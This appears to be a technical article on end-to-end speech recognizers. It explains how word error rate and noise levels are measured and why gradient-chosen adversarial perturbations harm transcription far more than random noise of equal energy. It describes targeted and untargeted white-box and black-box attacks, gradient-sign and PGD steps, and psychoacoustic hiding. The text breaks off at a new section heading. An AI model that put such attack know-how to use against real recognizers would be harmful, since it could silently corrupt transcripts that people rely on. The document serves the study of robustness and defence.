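# How end-to-end speech recognizers cope with ordinary noise and with adversarial noise

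## How end-to-end speech recognizers work and how noise is measured

A speech recognizer is a program that converts spoken language into text, and engineers usually judge it by the share of words it gets wrong. The speech is often degraded before it reaches the recognizer. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) describes smart speakers, conference systems and wearable assistants that capture a voice from metres away, after room reflections and competing sounds have changed the waveform.

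Ordinary noise, such as traffic, chatter, music or room echo, raises a recognizer's error rate. An adversarial perturbation is added sound computed to make the transcript wrong, often using the recognizer's own internal numbers, and it can be as quiet as a faint hiss. Engineers have long worked on making recognizers cope with ordinary noise. Testing whether that work also protects against adversarial perturbations requires comparing the two kinds of noise at equal size, which is difficult because papers on noise and papers on attacks tend to measure size differently.

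Nearly all the recognizers discussed here are end-to-end systems. In the older design, which Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues call classical in *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023), an acoustic model scored speech sounds, a dictionary supplied pronunciations, a language model scored word sequences, and a search combined the results. Engineers built many of these parts separately. An end-to-end recognizer replaces them with a single neural network, trained on recordings and their transcripts to map audio directly to text. Every calculation from the sound to the score of a transcript is differentiable. Training uses the derivatives to adjust the network's weights, and an attacker who has a copy of the network can use them to work out how to change the sound.

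### From waveform to text

Suppose a person takes 0.4 seconds to say the word "see" into a phone. The phone stores the microphone signal as a list of numbers called samples, commonly 16,000 per second, so the word becomes 6,400 samples. In 16-bit audio, each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767.

Most recognizers first convert the samples into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment. Whisper and Conformer, two designs described below, both cut the sound into windows of 25 milliseconds, start a new window every 10 milliseconds, and record 80 bands per window. The word "see" gives roughly 40 columns of 80 numbers. (wav2vec 2.0, also described below, skips the spectrogram and computes its own features from the raw samples, one vector about every 20 milliseconds.)

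An encoder then turns these columns into a shorter sequence of vectors, each of which summarizes the sound at one moment, taking into account the sound around it. If the encoder keeps one vector for every 40 milliseconds, there are ten vectors for the three letters in the transcript. Nobody has marked which vectors belong to the "s" and which to each "e", and the designs differ mainly in how they handle these missing labels. Real systems often write fragments of words instead of letters, but the procedure is the same.

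*Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced the method now known as CTC, which adds one symbol, the blank, to the alphabet. For each of the ten vectors, the network outputs a probability for every letter and for the blank. A path is any choice of one symbol per vector. Merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks turns a path into text. In an example from Prabhavalkar and colleagues, which uses the same three letters, the path s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank gives "see". Without the blank between the two runs of "e", merging would leave "se".

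With ten vectors there are 924 different paths that read "see". The probability of the word is the sum over all of them, and the probability of each path is a product of ten numbers:

P(see | audio) = sum over paths of [ P(symbol 1 | vector 1) × … × P(symbol 10 | vector 10) ]

Multiplying in this way assumes that, given the encoder's output, the choice at one vector does not depend on the choice at any other. A CTC output layer therefore does not use the letters already written when choosing the next one. Any information about spelling or likely word order has to be in the encoder or in a separate language model added afterwards.

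The RNN Transducer, or RNN-T, drops part of that assumption. Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a prediction network, which uses the letters written so far to score what might come next. At each step the transducer combines these scores with the encoder's. In Graves's version it adds the two scores for each symbol, exponentiates the sum and rescales the results into probabilities. The blank now moves the process on to the next vector. At each vector the network may write no letter, one letter or several, and then a blank. For "see", a path over ten vectors holds three letters and ten blanks and always ends with a blank, so there are 220 possible paths.

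Nobody has to list them. Let α(t, u) be the probability that the process has reached vector t with u letters written. There are only two ways to get there, by moving on from the previous vector or by writing a letter at this one:

α(t, u) = α(t−1, u) × P(blank at t−1, u) + α(t, u−1) × P(next letter at t, u−1)

Filling in a small grid with this rule gives the total probability of the transcript. The loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of that probability.

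CTC and RNN-T both process the encoder's vectors from left to right. If the encoder also needs little or no future sound, text can appear while the person is still speaking, which engineers call streaming. Graves's original transducer could not stream because its encoder scanned the whole recording in both directions.

An attention decoder has no explicit paths at all. Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, built a recognizer, LAS for short, with an encoder they named the listener and a decoder they named the speller. The speller writes one character at a time. Before each character it computes a score between its current internal state and every encoder vector, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. That average, together with the state, determines the probabilities for the next character. For "see" there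 are four such steps, because the decoder also has to output an end marker:

P(see | audio) = P(s | audio) × P(e | s, audio) × P(e | se, audio) × P(end | see, audio)

Each factor depends on the entire recording and all earlier output, so the independence assumption no longer applies. The basic design has to wait for the whole recording, and it does not force the weights to move steadily from the beginning of the audio to the end. The decoder predicts the end marker like any other token, so it can stop before the speech ends or keep writing afterward. Fluent output that does not correspond to anything said in the audio is called hallucination.

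When in use, the speller also depends on its own earlier output, including any mistakes, whereas in training it normally receives the correct previous characters. Chan and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by feeding it characters sampled from its own predictions 10% of the time during training.

Whisper, OpenAI's family of recognizers, is a later design that uses attention. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) paired an encoder with a decoder, both Transformers (networks built around the same attention calculation). They trained models with 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, cut into 30-second segments. The decoder's output starts with markers for the language and the task (transcription or translation), and another marker indicates segments without speech. For some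 training examples, they also gave the decoder the text that came before the segment so that it could use longer context.

Whisper's designers added no artificial noise to the original training data and relied on the variety of the web recordings. For LAS, Chan and colleagues used a room simulator to add noise and echo, which produced twenty times as much training audio. Both recognizers have an attention decoder, so comparing only their architectures would miss the large difference in their exposure to noise during training.

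### Conformer and wav2vec 2.0

RNN-T is a way of producing text, Conformer is an encoder, and wav2vec 2.0 is a way of training an encoder before it has seen any transcripts. A single recognizer could in principle use all three, but papers often list them as if they were competing systems. *Mitigating Closed-Model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling* (Yang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) does this, for example.

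*Conformer* (Gulati, Qin and colleagues, 2020) builds its encoder from a repeated block. In each block, self-attention lets each moment of the recording draw on every other moment, and convolution combines each moment with its close neighbours. A small feed-forward network sits before and after this pair. The original Conformer recognizers used a transducer decoder, which made them RNN-T systems. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) fitted one small Conformer encoder design with a CTC output, an RNN-T decoder and an attention decoder in turn. Because the encoder design stayed the same, differences in behaviour are much easier to trace to how each system produces text.

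wav2vec 2.0 concerns an earlier stage. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, wanted to learn from recordings that nobody has transcribed. A stack of convolutions turns the waveform into vectors, and the procedure hides about 49% of them, in stretches of roughly 300 milliseconds. At the same time it translates the unhidden originals into entries from a learned inventory of sound units, with room for up to 102,400 combinations. For each hidden moment a Transformer has to pick the right unit out of 101 candidates, where the 100 wrong ones come from other hidden moments of the same recording. Doing well at this requires a good internal description of speech, and no transcript enters into it. Afterwards the team added one output layer and trained on transcribed speech with the CTC loss. A "wav2vec 2.0 recognizer" is therefore usually a pretrained Transformer encoder with a CTC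 output.

A recognizer labelled wav2vec 2.0 may not have been pretrained. Yang and colleagues state that theirs follows the setup "large from scratch". Baevski and colleagues use that phrase in their results for a comparison network trained without unlabelled audio. If Yang and colleagues followed that setup literally, their results concern the wav2vec 2.0 architecture without the pretraining it is named for.

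Developers mix encoders and decoders freely. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of recognizers, counts the combinations among its open-source entries in March 2026, shown below. TDT is a variant of RNN-T that also predicts how long each piece of text lasts, and the last column holds decoders that began as large language models.

| Encoder | CTC | RNN-T or TDT | Transformer decoder | Language model |
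|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer-based | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Whisper-based | 3 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| Self-supervised (wav2vec 2.0 and similar) | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

### Counting wrong words

Word error rate, or WER, compares the recognizer's output with a correct transcript. A program lines the two up in whatever way needs the fewest corrections, and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. With N words in the correct transcript,

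WER = 100% × (S + D + I) / N

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, give an example in which background noise spoiled the end of a seven-word sentence:

| Spoken | to | their | sorrow | they | were | soon | undeceived | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | to | their | sorrow | they | were | assumes | under | seats |
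| Error | | | | | | substituted | substituted | inserted |

That makes three errors over seven words, or 43%.

Insertions have no upper limit, so WER can exceed 100%. If a person says "stop" and the recognizer outputs "thank you for watching", one substitution and three insertions for a single spoken word give a WER of 400%. In an attack reported by Lu and colleagues, an LAS recognizer returned 22 words for a 13-word sentence. Correcting the output takes at least 16 edits, for a WER of 123%, even though it contains six of the spoken words, including the closing phrase "anything else he said". An empty output would have had a lower WER, exactly 100%. Saini and colleagues do not cap WER at 100%, because large numbers of insertions are a sign of hallucination.

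WER also counts differences that don't matter to readers, such as "twenty" against "20" or a contraction that the reference transcript splits in two. Radford and colleagues wrote a program that removes such differences before scoring, and on several datasets it cut the measured WER by up to half. The Open ASR Leaderboard uses a normalization close to theirs, and FFASR uses the same program. Papers that normalize text differently can report quite different WERs for the same output, so comparisons within one paper are safest.

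In attack papers, the meaning of WER depends on the type of attack. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong transcript, so a high WER means that the attack worked. A targeted attack aims at a particular transcript chosen by the attacker, and many papers compute WER against that transcript instead. *Dompteur* (2021) defines a successful adversarial example as one with a WER of 0%, which means that the recognizer wrote exactly what the attacker wanted, not that it transcribed the speech correctly.

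### How much noise

The standard measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. The power of a sound is the average of its squared samples, and, as *Human Speech Perception in Noise* (2024) sets out,

SNR in decibels = 10 × log10 (speech power / noise power)

At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal power, a higher figure means quieter noise, and below zero the noise is the stronger of the two. Since power goes with the square of amplitude, the typical size of the noise samples relative to the speech samples is 10 to the power of −SNR/20:

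| SNR | Noise power relative to speech | Noise amplitude relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 100% | 100% |
| 10 dB | 10% | 32% |
| 20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| 40 dB | 0.01% | 1% |

The attacks in *TransferBreaker* (2026) have a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 27 dB, which means the perturbation has about 1/500 of the energy of the speech and about 4.5% of its amplitude. To mix a recorded noise into speech at a chosen SNR in dB, an experimenter multiplies every noise sample by √(speech power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10))) and adds the result to the speech.

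The SNR also depends on the stretch of the recording over which power is averaged. Suppose half of a recording is pauses and the background is a steady hum. Averaged over the full recording, the speech has half the power it has while the person is talking, so the SNR is 3 dB lower than if only the talking is counted. Saini and colleagues count only samples in which the target voice is active. Short noises cause a larger discrepancy. If a door slams for a tenth of a second in a ten-second clip, its power during the slam is a hundred times its average over the clip. At a nominal SNR of 10 dB, the slam would then be 10 dB above the average level of the speech. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020) avoids this by using only segments in which both speech and noise are active.

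Attack papers often report segmental SNR. The usual version computes a separate SNR in decibels for each short frame and averages the results. Take two frames with speech powers of 100 and 1, and noise of power 1 in both. The plain SNR is 10 × log10(101/2), or 17 dB, while the two frames have 20 dB and 0 dB, which average to 10. Quiet passages, where the noise is exposed, thus count for much more. Pizzi and colleagues prefer this measure as closer to human hearing. *Dompteur* also uses it, but only as an approximation of the noise a person perceives. (The noise suppression challenge uses the words "segmental SNR" for its own selective calculation, so the name alone does not settle which formula is behind a number.)

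A third measure looks only at peaks. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took the largest sample of the perturbation and the largest sample of the speech, converted both to decibels and subtracted:

relative loudness = 20 × log10 (peak of perturbation) − 20 × log10 (peak of speech)

A perturbation whose peak is 3% of the speech peak measures −30 dB. Lu and colleagues use this sign convention, as does *WaveGuard* (2021), so a more negative number means a quieter perturbation. Pizzi and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and would report the same perturbation as +30 dB. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) requires the perturbation's peak to stay a set number of decibels below that of the speech.

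These peak figures differ from an SNR in more than sign, because the peaks of speech are much higher than its average level. Suppose speech peaks at five times its typical (root-mean-square) amplitude, and a perturbation stays near its own maximum throughout, at a tenth of the speech peak. The peak measure gives −20 dB, but the perturbation has half the typical amplitude of the speech, so the SNR is only 6 dB.

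Many attacks use a simpler limit still, a cap on the perturbation's L-infinity norm, which is its largest absolute sample value. *WaveGuard* lists caps of 100 and 400 from earlier work on the 16-bit scale, or 0.3% and 1.2% of the largest possible sample value, and starts its own attacks at 500, which it calls fairly perceptible. The cap does not depend on how loud the speech is, so converting it to decibels also requires the recordings. On the cleaner of the two test sets that Lu and colleagues use, a cap of 4,000 corresponds to −12.25 dB on the peak measure and a cap of 2,000 to −18.25 dB.

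Yang and colleagues state both an amplitude cap of 0.01 and an SNR of 10 dB for their adversarial noise, but the two limits describe the same amount of noise only for particular recordings. If samples range from −1 to 1, as is common, the cap keeps the typical amplitude of the noise at or below 0.01. The SNR can then be 10 dB or lower only if the speech has a typical amplitude of about 0.03 or less, which is quiet. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, even noise at the cap in every sample gives an SNR of 20 dB.

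All of these measures are computed from the numbers in an audio file, and a listener may judge the noise differently. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) compared a plain attack with one that shifts the perturbation towards frequencies where hearing is insensitive or where the recording drowns it out. The second attack added more noise power, giving it a lower SNR, but it scored better on PESQ, a formula that estimates how people would rate sound quality. At equal SNR its advantage would presumably have been larger. The timing of noise also affects how audible it is. *TransferBreaker* attributes most of its small loss in PESQ to a steady hiss in the silences between words, where no speech covers it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) rejects SNR as a measure of audible noise for similar reasons, and Carlini and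 Wagner concede that their own measure may be imperfect. Listening tests are needed to determine how loud a perturbation must be before people notice it.

Noticing a noise is also different from being hindered by it. According to *Speech Loudness in Broadcasting and Streaming* (2024), the share of words people identify rises along an S-shaped curve as SNR increases, and listening can take considerable effort even when they identify every word.

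### Ordinary noise, reverberation and adversarial perturbations

Ordinary noise is any sound that nobody designed to affect a recognizer. In the simplest case, it is added to the speech signal sample by sample. Examples include traffic, ventilation and babble, the mixture of many conversations in a cafeteria. Babble is difficult to handle because it is itself speech. Experimenters use recordings of such sounds as well as random noise, which a computer draws from a probability distribution. This is usually white Gaussian noise, a hiss with equal power at all frequencies. Few real places sound like it, but anyone can reproduce it at an exact level. Experimenters can choose either kind of noise before they choose a recognizer.

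Reverberation is the persistence of a sound through its reflections from walls and furniture. The impulse response, the signal that a microphone would record after a single sharp click, describes a room's effect between one talker and one microphone. Convolution simulates the room by replacing each speech sample with a copy of the impulse response, scaled by that sample, and adding up the overlapping copies. Reverberation is usually measured by the time the sound takes to fall by 60 dB, to a thousandth of its amplitude. In an office that Saini and colleagues measured, this took about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 seconds with furniture and 0.3 seconds with absorber panels. The echo gets louder when the talker speaks up, unlike the noise of a passing lorry. SNR can be no guide to reverberation, because the formula in *FFASR* counts reflected speech as speech, so two recordings with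 the same SNR can differ greatly in how much the syllables run together.

An adversarial perturbation is a signal computed to make a recognizer fail while staying within a size limit. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss for the correct transcript within that limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a sentence and minimizes the loss for that sentence. Pizzi and colleagues show a recording of "but you know more about that than i do sir" that is transcribed as "yes my dear watson i have solved the mystery" once the perturbation is added. A white-box attacker can read the network's weights and calculate how to change each of the thousands of audio samples. A black-box attacker can at most send audio in and study the output; Yang and colleagues allow theirs 10,000 such queries. The perturbation is usually added to the speech, as traffic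 noise is, so SNR is calculated the same way for both. But it is computed for a particular network, and usually for a particular recording, so it may have much less effect on a different recognizer.

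## Why theory predicts that a chosen perturbation does more damage than random noise

A recognizer may correctly transcribe almost every noisy version of a recording and still fail on one with the same amount of noise. Average-case robustness is the probability that the transcript stays correct when noise is drawn from some distribution. Worst-case robustness is stricter and requires the transcript to stay correct under every perturbation up to a given size. Olivier and Raj (2022) apply this distinction to speech recognizers in *There is more than one kind of robustness*.

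Robustness to most perturbations and robustness to the worst one can differ even in very simple models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes linear regression on Gaussian data. Requiring the model to withstand all but a small fixed fraction of perturbations barely reduces its accuracy when the data have many dimensions, but requiring it to withstand the worst perturbation reduces accuracy however many dimensions there are.

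### The first-order argument

Treat the n samples of a recording as one vector x, and let L(x) be the recognizer's loss for the correct transcript. The gradient g lists how fast the loss changes as each sample changes. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ = L(x) + |g| × |δ| × cos θ

where |g| and |δ| are the lengths of the two vectors (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) and θ is the angle between them. Suppose the perturbation must have length e. An attacker who knows g points δ along it, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by e|g|.

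Random noise points in a random direction. The cosine of the angle between it and g is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1 and no direction is special, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√n in size, and the loss changes by about e|g|/√n. The change is negative as often as positive, so half of all random noises make the correct transcript slightly more probable.

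Two perturbations with the same vector length have the same energy and so the same SNR. At equal SNR, the chosen perturbation moves the loss √n times as far as random noise, where n is the number of samples, so it can be 10 × log10(n) decibels quieter for the same effect. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second gives n = 160,000 and √n = 400, a gap of 52 dB. White noise at an SNR of 20 dB would move the loss about as much as a chosen perturbation at 72 dB. If the speech has a typical sample value of 3,000 on the 16-bit scale, that perturbation is less than one unit per sample, too small for the file format to store accurately.

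Since the first-order effect of random noise averages to zero, its average harm has to come from the next term of the expansion, which involves the matrix H of second derivatives. For white Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each sample,

average rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) × trace(H)

where the trace is the sum of the loss's curvatures along the n axes. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) and *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) both contain this expansion. On a recording that the recognizer handles well, the loss is already low and has more room to rise than to fall, so one would expect a positive trace. *Invariant backpropagation* works out one case exactly. For a single linear unit trained with a logarithmic loss, the trace equals |g|².

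The first-order term grows with the amplitude of the noise, while the curvature term grows with its power. Once curvature causes most of the harm from random noise, each extra decibel of noise therefore reduces the predicted gap by about a decibel, as long as the chosen perturbation is still small enough for the linear formula to apply.

### When each sample has a cap

If the limit is a cap of c on each sample instead of the total energy, the attacker's best first-order choice is to change every sample by exactly c, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The loss then rises by c times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Noise that also changes every sample by c, but with random signs, typically moves the loss by c|g|, so

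gap in amplitude = (sum of absolute gradient entries) / |g|

This ratio ranges from 1, when only one sample matters, to √n, when all matter equally. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) showed in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that it approaches about 0.8√n for a linear classifier whose weight vector points in a random direction. For the ten-second recording, that is 319, or 50 dB. If the gradient were nonzero at only 1% of the samples, the gap would shrink to about 30 dB, because the cap stops the attacker from concentrating the perturbation in those samples.

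The argument goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which pointed out that many tiny changes to the input can add up to one large change in a linear model's output. If the change to each input value is capped at a fixed size, the effect of the most damaging perturbation can grow in proportion to n, the number of input values. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many common networks before training, the effect grows more slowly, in proportion to √n, because standard initialization makes the weights smaller when there are more inputs.

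*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, by Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), provides a rough check of this prediction on speech. They tested DeepSpeech 2, a CTC recognizer, and Espresso, which has an attention decoder. They took a single gradient-sign step on 100 recordings, and separately added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A sign step of 0.01 has the same power as that noise.

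| Added to the speech | WER, DeepSpeech 2 | WER, Espresso |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 20.9% | 11.9% |
| Sign step, 0.01 | 77.9% | 65.3% |
| Sign step, 0.001 (20 dB quieter) | 34.6% | 10.2% |
| Sign step, 0.0001 (40 dB quieter) | 14.5% | 4.7% |

The chosen perturbation does more damage than random noise, as predicted, but the gap is smaller than predicted. The sign step does as much damage as the noise at a level somewhere between 20 and 40 dB lower for DeepSpeech 2, and slightly less than 20 dB lower for Espresso. Part of the shortfall may come from the attack, which stepped towards a randomly chosen wrong phrase instead of directly away from the correct one.

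### Random, semi-random and worst-case noise

A perturbation can change the loss without changing the transcript. To change the transcript, it has to move the recording across a decision boundary, the surface on which two outputs score equally. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculates the distance to the boundary in different kinds of directions, extending the analysis of simpler classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015).

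Let r be the distance to the nearest point of the boundary, which is also the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Now pick m directions at random and let an attacker combine them freely, but use no others. Fawzi and colleagues call this semi-random noise. On average the m directions capture a share m/n of the squared length of the worst direction, and for a flat boundary this gives

distance to the boundary within the m directions ≈ r × √(n/m)

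The noise is random when m = 1, which gives a factor of √n, and is the ordinary worst case when m = n. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds around the formula that hold with high probability. In the plotted setting, the bounds are within about 15% of the formula for m of 250 or more. They are much wider for a single random direction (m = 1), because that direction may be almost parallel to the boundary.

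An attacker who wants a perturbation to be inaudible, or to survive being played through a loudspeaker, has to give up many directions. By this formula, the resulting disadvantage is modest. In the ten-second recording, an attacker confined to 1,600 random directions, 1% of the total, needs a perturbation with ten times the amplitude of the unrestricted one. That is 20 dB louder, but still 32 dB quieter than random noise with the same effect.

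The theorem applies to a curved boundary only if the boundary is almost flat over the distance that the noise travels. Random noise travels about √n times r, and over that distance a surface with radius of curvature R bends away from its tangent by roughly nr²/2R. For the bend to be small compared with r, R must be much larger than nr/2. For a single random direction, the theorem requires R to be at least 5nr, which for ten seconds of audio is 800,000 times the distance to the boundary.

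Fawzi and colleagues could not measure curvature in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of image classifiers' decision boundaries. The boundaries in these slices were nearly straight, except where several classes met. They also compared the formula with the smallest perturbations they could find for four combinations of network and image collection, with m between n/100 and n. On average, the measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. Fawzi and colleagues did not test speech recognizers, but √n for their larger networks was about 400, the same as for ten seconds of speech.

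### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the errors that random noise causes and infer how close the nearest adversarial perturbation must be. Take a correctly handled input, add white Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times over, and let μ be the share of noisy versions that fail. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it matters. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however large n is. So

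distance to the boundary = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so a failure rate of 1% puts the boundary at 2.33σ. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√n, or 400σ for the ten-second recording. The nearest error is then 172 times closer than a typical noisy version.

| Noisy versions that fail | Distance to the boundary | Gap for ten seconds of audio |
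|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 49.9 dB |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 44.7 dB |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 42.2 dB |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 38.5 dB |

Reducing failures from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the boundary, so a recognizer can be highly reliable in white noise and still make errors on inputs very close to the original. The formula also implies that if training lets a recognizer tolerate twice the noise amplitude at the same failure rate, the boundary is twice as far away. Robustness to random noise and robustness to chosen perturbations then both improve by 6 dB, and the gap between them stays the same.

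Ford and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% failure rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps. Most images fell close to the predicted line, but individual cases varied more. For a picture of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to one wrong label. They found that label at 0.189, and when they searched for any wrong label, they found a different one at 0.024. A network trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits was an exception, since it resisted small perturbations better without doing better in noise.

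They also use a theorem that does not assume a flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of noisy versions fails, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. This holds for any set of failures in the space of waveforms, so it applies to recognizers too. If white noise at 20 dB causes errors in 1% of the noisy versions of a ten-second recording, then a further change about 65 dB below the speech is enough to cause an error in at least half of all the noisy versions. But these recordings already contain noise, and an "error" may be one wrong word. A stronger conclusion requires counting only serious failures, which are rarer.

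Published word error rates cannot simply replace μ, because they average over many recordings, often with one draw of noise each, whereas μ describes repeated draws for one recording. For example, a word error rate of 20% could come from a few recordings that always fail.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses a related theorem for data spread over a high-dimensional sphere and treats it as a warning about geometry. Real data may have much more structure than a sphere, and the book concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

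### Recorded noise and filterbank features

White noise spreads its power evenly over all directions, which traffic and chatter do not. Franceschi and colleagues extended the flat-boundary result to Gaussian noise of any spectrum. Up to a constant,

gap in amplitude = 1 / √(sum over directions of share of noise power × share of squared gradient)

For white noise this again gives a gap of √n, which is 52 dB for ten seconds of audio. If the noise and the gradient are both spread evenly over the same tenth of the directions, the gap falls to 42 dB. If all the noise lies in one direction that holds 1% of the squared gradient, the gap is only 20 dB. A hum in a direction where the gradient is zero has no first-order effect, however loud it is.

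Recorded noise differs in this way at equal SNR. *Pushing the boundaries of audiovisual word recognition using Residual Networks and LSTMs* (2018) reports widely varying error rates for six categories of recorded noise, each averaged over the same SNR levels. Noise from public places, mostly babble, caused the most errors, probably because its spectrum overlaps with that of speech. Babble also contains actual words, which a description of its spectrum doesn't capture. An attacker can use other parts of the spectrum. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) shows an example in which the perturbation stood out most at high frequencies, where speech has little energy.

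Filterbank features only halve the number of dimensions, since 80 numbers every 10 milliseconds make 8,000 per second, compared with 16,000 audio samples. At least half of the directions in waveform space therefore have no first-order effect on the features. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) exploits this kind of freedom by reversing short windows of the signal in time, which changes the waveform but preserves its magnitude spectrum.

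White noise wastes some of its energy in directions that the features do not register, which the attacker avoids. The factor of √n already includes that waste, so it stays at 400. If the noise filled only the 80,000 directions that the features register, the gap would be 49 dB. The number of directions that matter is probably smaller still, because neighbouring windows overlap.

*Dompteur* offers some evidence from recognizers restricted to narrower frequency bands. The attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining band, and its energy stayed roughly constant, as expected if a perturbation matters only in directions where the gradient is nonzero. But with a band of 300 to 3,000 Hz, only 11 of 20 targeted attacks succeeded within 1,000 steps, which the first-order formula does not account for.

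### Sequences and loud noise

The boundary theorems assume a classifier with a manageable number of classes. The probability in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem falls as the number of classes rises, and a recognizer that writes 50 characters from an alphabet of 27 has more than 10⁷¹ possible outputs. With that many outputs, the bounds are too wide to be useful. Olivier and Raj (2021) met a similar obstacle in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* when they adapted randomized smoothing, a defence developed for classifiers, to speech recognition.

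WER also counts damage word by word, which should narrow the gap. Suppose that each word depends only on its own 0.4 seconds of sound. Random noise raises the loss for some words and lowers it for others. These changes partly cancel in the total loss but not in WER, because a word that becomes more certain cannot make up for one that comes out wrong. The relevant n is then the 6,400 samples of one word, which gives a predicted gap of 38 dB. This is close to the roughly 40 dB that Olivier and Raj measured for Whisper, but the match may be a coincidence, since encoders combine sound from well beyond a single word and the white noise in that comparison was as strong as the speech.

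The errors that a rise in loss produces depend on the decoder. In an example from *TransferBreaker*, an attack made Whisper transcribe a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and thanks for watching. CTC recognizers in the same experiments mostly substituted or dropped words, and the errors stayed local.

Noise at a 0 dB signal-to-noise ratio is far too large for a local linear approximation. Most filterbank features are logarithms of energy, and a logarithm is nearly linear only for changes that are small relative to the energy already present. Noise raises the level in a band by about 3 dB where the speech is equally strong, and by 40 dB in a pause where the recording had a ten-thousandth of the noise's energy.

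Even a quiet perturbation can be too large for the loss to stay approximately linear. If the loss were linear, the PGD attack that Żelasko and colleagues ran would have ended at the same perturbation as their single sign step, given the same target phrase. With perturbations capped at 0.01, PGD produced a WER of 97.5% on DeepSpeech 2 and 22.6% on Espresso, while the single step produced 77.9% and 65.3%. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner followed the loss for a target sentence along the gradient-sign direction. The loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off long before the recognizer output the sentence, although single steps did produce untargeted errors. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also found that networks are less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in random ones. *TransferBreaker* argues that first-order effects dominate at its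 SNR of 27 dB, but relies on earlier work for this claim.

Even where the approximation holds, the ratio √n between the effects of chosen and random noise doesn't predict a recognizer's error rate. The gradient norm |g| multiplies both effects and cancels, so the ratio is the same for every recognizer that takes the same number of samples. An RNN-T and a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer could have the same predicted gap but very different error rates at 20 dB. Predicting those rates would require measuring each recognizer's gradients, curvatures and boundary distances on actual speech.

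The theory also doesn't predict how much the perturbation will affect a second recognizer. To first order, the effect depends on the cosine between the perturbation and the second recognizer's gradient, and the theory gives no value for that cosine. If the two are unrelated, the perturbation does no more damage than random noise. With a cosine of just 0.1, it would do 40 times as much damage as random noise of the same energy, an advantage of 32 dB.

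## Experiments that add recorded or synthetic noise at a set level

The theory predicts how much more damage a chosen perturbation does than random noise, but it gives no error rates for either. To measure them for ordinary noise, engineers mix it into clean recordings at a series of signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) and calculate the word error rate (WER) at each level. The resulting curve of WER against SNR describes average-case robustness but does not measure the worst case.

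### Mixing speech and noise

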